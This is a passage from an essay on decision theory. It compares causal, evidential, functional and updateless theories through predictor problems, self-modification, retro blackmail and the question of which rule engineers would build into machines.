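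Rewriting on Monday will affect what the Tuesday predictor sees, so under CDT, installing a rule that one-boxes against him is worth an extra $979,000. The program can't influence the Sunday predictor's boxes, and one-boxing against him would only give up $1,000. It therefore installs a rule that takes one box against the Tuesday predictor and both boxes against the Sunday predictor. The Sunday predictor expected this, so his box B is almost certainly empty.

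| Rule the program follows | Tuesday scan | Sunday scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, unchanged | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| The successor a CDT agent would choose | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,001,000 |
| FDT | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

Rewriting can influence the predictor only if it happens before he gets his information. If he makes his forecast on Friday using Sunday's scan, Monday's rewriting has no influence on him. The same goes for copies, so under CDT Twinky has a reason to bind herself to silence before the cloning but not after it.

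Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail" problem shows how an enemy could exploit this. A researcher has a copy of a machine's original code. He can release a virus that would harm them both, and the machine can pay him less than the damage it would suffer to have the virus removed. He will release it only if he is confident, from the code he has, that the machine will pay. After he copies the code but before he decides, the machine gets a chance to rewrite itself. If it follows CDT, it reasons that nothing it does now can alter the researcher's copy, and that if he releases the virus, paying will be better than suffering the damage. So it leaves itself willing to pay, and the researcher can predict this. A machine that follows FDT would refuse to pay, so he would not release the virus.

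Rationalists find it ugly that the successor treats two similar predictors differently because of a moment on Monday. A defender of CDT can answer that the moment is not arbitrary, because the new rule can have effects only from then on, and CDT evaluates choices by their effects. This explains the difference in treatment, but the successor still doesn't get the money, which the defender will say was already out of reach by Monday.

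The difference between FDT and the successor of CDT is usually smaller for an engineer, because nobody can have scanned a machine she hasn't built yet. The difference returns if the predictor studied the engineer herself. If he worked out last year what she would install and filled the boxes accordingly, a CDT engineer will build a machine that two-boxes with that one predictor.

A follower of EDT would choose yet another successor. She can treat her choice of rule as evidence about an old scan, so she would install one-boxing against the Sunday predictor too, unless she already knew what was in his boxes. But if she were worried about the smoking lesion and hadn't noticed her own urge to smoke, she might install a rule against smoking, which FDT would not recommend. Demski claims only that followers of the academic theories would prefer FDT in many problems, and that claim is right.

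Self-endorsement has limits as a test. An FDT agent in MacAskill's world of burnings would give up FDT if she could, so FDT endorses itself only in problems where the rewards depend on behaviour, which its defenders call "fair". A worthless theory could also pass the test. If a machine always picks the first option on its list and has a rule against changing its rules, it will never give up that theory. Demski allows that FDT may not be the only theory stable in this way, and he isn't certain that it is fully stable.

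### From a good rule to a good act

Everyone in this debate can accept that a CDT agent would, given time, replace her procedure. Concluding that CDT is false requires a further principle connecting rules to acts, such as that if it is rational to install a rule, it is rational to do what the rule later requires. Dividing the questions as MacAskill does therefore moves the dispute to this principle. He has to hold that a disposition it is rational to have can lead to an irrational act, as with the honest daughter, and that a disposition it is irrational to have can lead to a rational act, as with a two-boxer who could have changed her ways in time.

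The bridge conflicts with Guaranteed Payoffs, MacAskill's principle that someone who is certain of the outcome of each act should choose the best outcome. Installing the rule "take Left even if you see a bomb" before the predictor in Bomb makes his forecast saves $100 and adds an extremely small risk of death. If installing it is rational, the bridge implies that the woman who sees the bomb should take Left, but Guaranteed Payoffs implies that she should take Right. No theory can satisfy both principles in this case, so each side keeps one and gives up the other.

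Defenders of CDT can point out that philosophers seldom reject an ethical theory over this problem. Utilitarianism may well imply that people should not reason as utilitarians, but few of its critics think this alone refutes it.

The comparison helps CDT, but only when it is made with certain kinds of self-effacement. Some procedures differ from the standard they serve because people can't calculate well enough. A chess player who could search every game to its end wouldn't need rules about the queen. Other procedures are useful because people can tell how someone is disposed to act. Strangers would treat the honest daughter better for being honest, however fast she could calculate. CDT's need for a successor is of this second kind, so unlimited intelligence wouldn't remove it. The CDT agent is therefore more like the utilitarian whose calculating manner puts people off than like the chess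 player.

Rationalists can also question how far intuition supports Guaranteed Payoffs. It sounds obvious that an act certain to make things worse is irrational, and almost as obvious that a rational *person* would never perform such an act, or that performing it is bad policy. Yet where there are good predictors, performing it can be excellent policy, and even CDT recommends becoming the kind of person who would do so. If the original intuition covered all three claims, only the claim about acts supports CDT. A defender of CDT can reply that her intuition was always about acts, and it is hard to see how anyone could show her that she is wrong about that.

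Parfit's robbery counts against the bridge principle as stated, because it was rational for the man to take the drug but his ravings afterwards are not rational. FDT's defenders could restrict the principle to rules that an agent follows by deliberating. The man could then stay sane and ignore the robber's threats, and a robber who could foresee this would have as little reason to make them as if the man were drugged. The restriction is sensible, but its defenders still have to explain why an act inherits rationality from a rule for deliberating and not from a drug. The obvious answer is that a person who deliberates is still choosing, and her choice settles what the predictor foresaw. But that is FDT's original claim about the act itself, and anyone who accepts it doesn't need the bridge principle.

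Rationalists disagree among themselves about how far the right procedure can differ from the correct theory. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Garrabrant says that he partly holds the view that an updateless form of EDT, applied to the agent's algorithm, is correct for an ideal reasoner. But a non-ideal agent who pretends to be ideal may cause a catastrophe, so she sometimes shouldn't follow the correct theory. Demski calls this "Scott's Paradox" and expects better concepts to dissolve it, because true rationality should be a sound guide for the limited agents who actually exist. Like the chess player's, Garrabrant's gap between theory and procedure wouldn't arise for a perfect reasoner. Still, if Demski's requirement is right, the theory Garrabrant describes also fails to meet it.

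### What the word "rational" is for

Christiano makes the best-known case that the dispute is semantic, but his claim covers less of it than people often suggest. In *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, a transcript of his conversation with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he places the theories along two axes. One runs from causal to evidential reasoning, and he thinks nearly everyone, rationalists included, is uncertain about it. The other runs from updating to updatelessness, and it is the only axis on which he thinks the two communities mostly differ over what decision theory is for and how to use words such as "right".

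Christiano says that people who build AI systems want a theory they can encode in a machine, and that the disagreement disappears once one asks which theory that should be. In his view, causal decision theorists wouldn't recommend building a machine that uses CDT, because doing so would have bad consequences. Most of them would also agree that they should stop doing what is right by their own theory if they could. This is partly a prediction, since Christiano admits that philosophers don't think much about this question. In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, Wiblin and Harris (2019) explain that they cut the discussion from the published interview because it was "too confusing and confused".

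Some people who favour CDT say they wouldn't build it into a machine, which supports Christiano. They can also easily accept his advice for daily life, which is, as a first approximation, to weigh the direct consequences of a decision along with the consequences of other people having expected it. Someone tempted to reveal a secret should consider that, if she were known to reveal secrets, nobody would have told her this one. A CDT agent who wants people to confide in her has good reason to make this a habit.

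But people who agree not to build CDT may still disagree about what to build. A CDT engineer would choose the successor that ignores old scans. Garrabrant mentions that one might prefer to build tools that are not updateless and don't identify with their algorithms. Unlike a mother choosing a decision rule for her daughter's sake, an engineer usually chooses one for her own, and the machine most useful to her may not be the most rational one. So in either tradition, the decision rule people would put in a machine is uncertain evidence of what they think is rational.

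Ben Garfinkel raises a more basic difficulty in *Realism and Rationality* (2019). He uses "realism" to mean, roughly, the view that there are some things we should do or think, and "anti-realism" to mean its denial. He observes that rationalists often call themselves anti-realists and yet argue that CDT and EDT are incorrect and FDT is correct. If there are no facts about what anyone should do, no decision theory is correct. He compares them to an atheist who eagerly follows debates about which god is the true one.

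Garfinkel suggests that the trouble comes partly from rationalist writing switching between treating a decision theory as a claim about what to do and treating it as an algorithm to run. He is sympathetic to realism but doesn't fully commit to it, because he finds it mysterious what the property of being what one should do could consist in.

A rationalist can answer that calling a choice "rational" is like giving medical advice. A doctor who recommends exercise relies on facts about what keeps people healthy and assumes that they want to be healthy, without needing any mysterious facts about what they should do. On this view, a decision theory is good if it gets people what they want. This is a respectable meaning of "rational", and FDT's defenders can use it to argue for their theory without being realists.

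It doesn't settle Bomb, though, because "gets people what they want" can mean two things there. Taking Left gets people more of what they want on average across everyone the predictor might study, while taking Right gets this woman what she wants now. Doctors rarely have to choose between the two, since a treatment that works on average is usually also the best guess for the patient in the room. An anti-realist has to choose which measure to use without believing that either is correct. Realism makes the dispute sharper, since at most one of two conflicting claims about the same act can then be true, but the dispute remains without it.

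### Two engineers

Choosing a rule for someone else is itself an act, so every decision theory applies to it. The theories agree about daughters and machines only when the chooser can influence whoever will later read or copy them, and without that influence the old disagreements return.

Suppose two engineers in different cities, who had the same training and reason in almost exactly the same way, each build a trading machine. The machines will make one deal with each other, on the terms the daughter had with the stranger, and neither can examine the other. Each engineer cares only about what her own machine earns. This is the problem Twinky and her clone faced, except that machines carry out the choices. If *q* is the probability that the other engineer builds an honest machine, a CDT engineer expects $3,000*q* from an honest machine and $1,000 + $4,000*q* from a dishonest one, so she builds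 a dishonest one. An engineer who follows EDT or FDT reasons that the other will almost certainly make the same choice she does. She expects about $3,000 from an honest machine and about $1,000 from a dishonest one, so she builds an honest one.

That case lies on Christiano's causal and evidential axis, and he called the dispute semantic only on the other axis, updatelessness. But the same thing happens there. Omega tosses a coin, sees tails, and tells an engineer that it will ask her next machine for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000 if it had predicted that, on hearing of tails, she would build a machine that pays. Once she hears of tails, an engineer who follows CDT or EDT builds a machine that refuses, while one who follows UDT builds a machine that pays, although both are answering the question of what to build.
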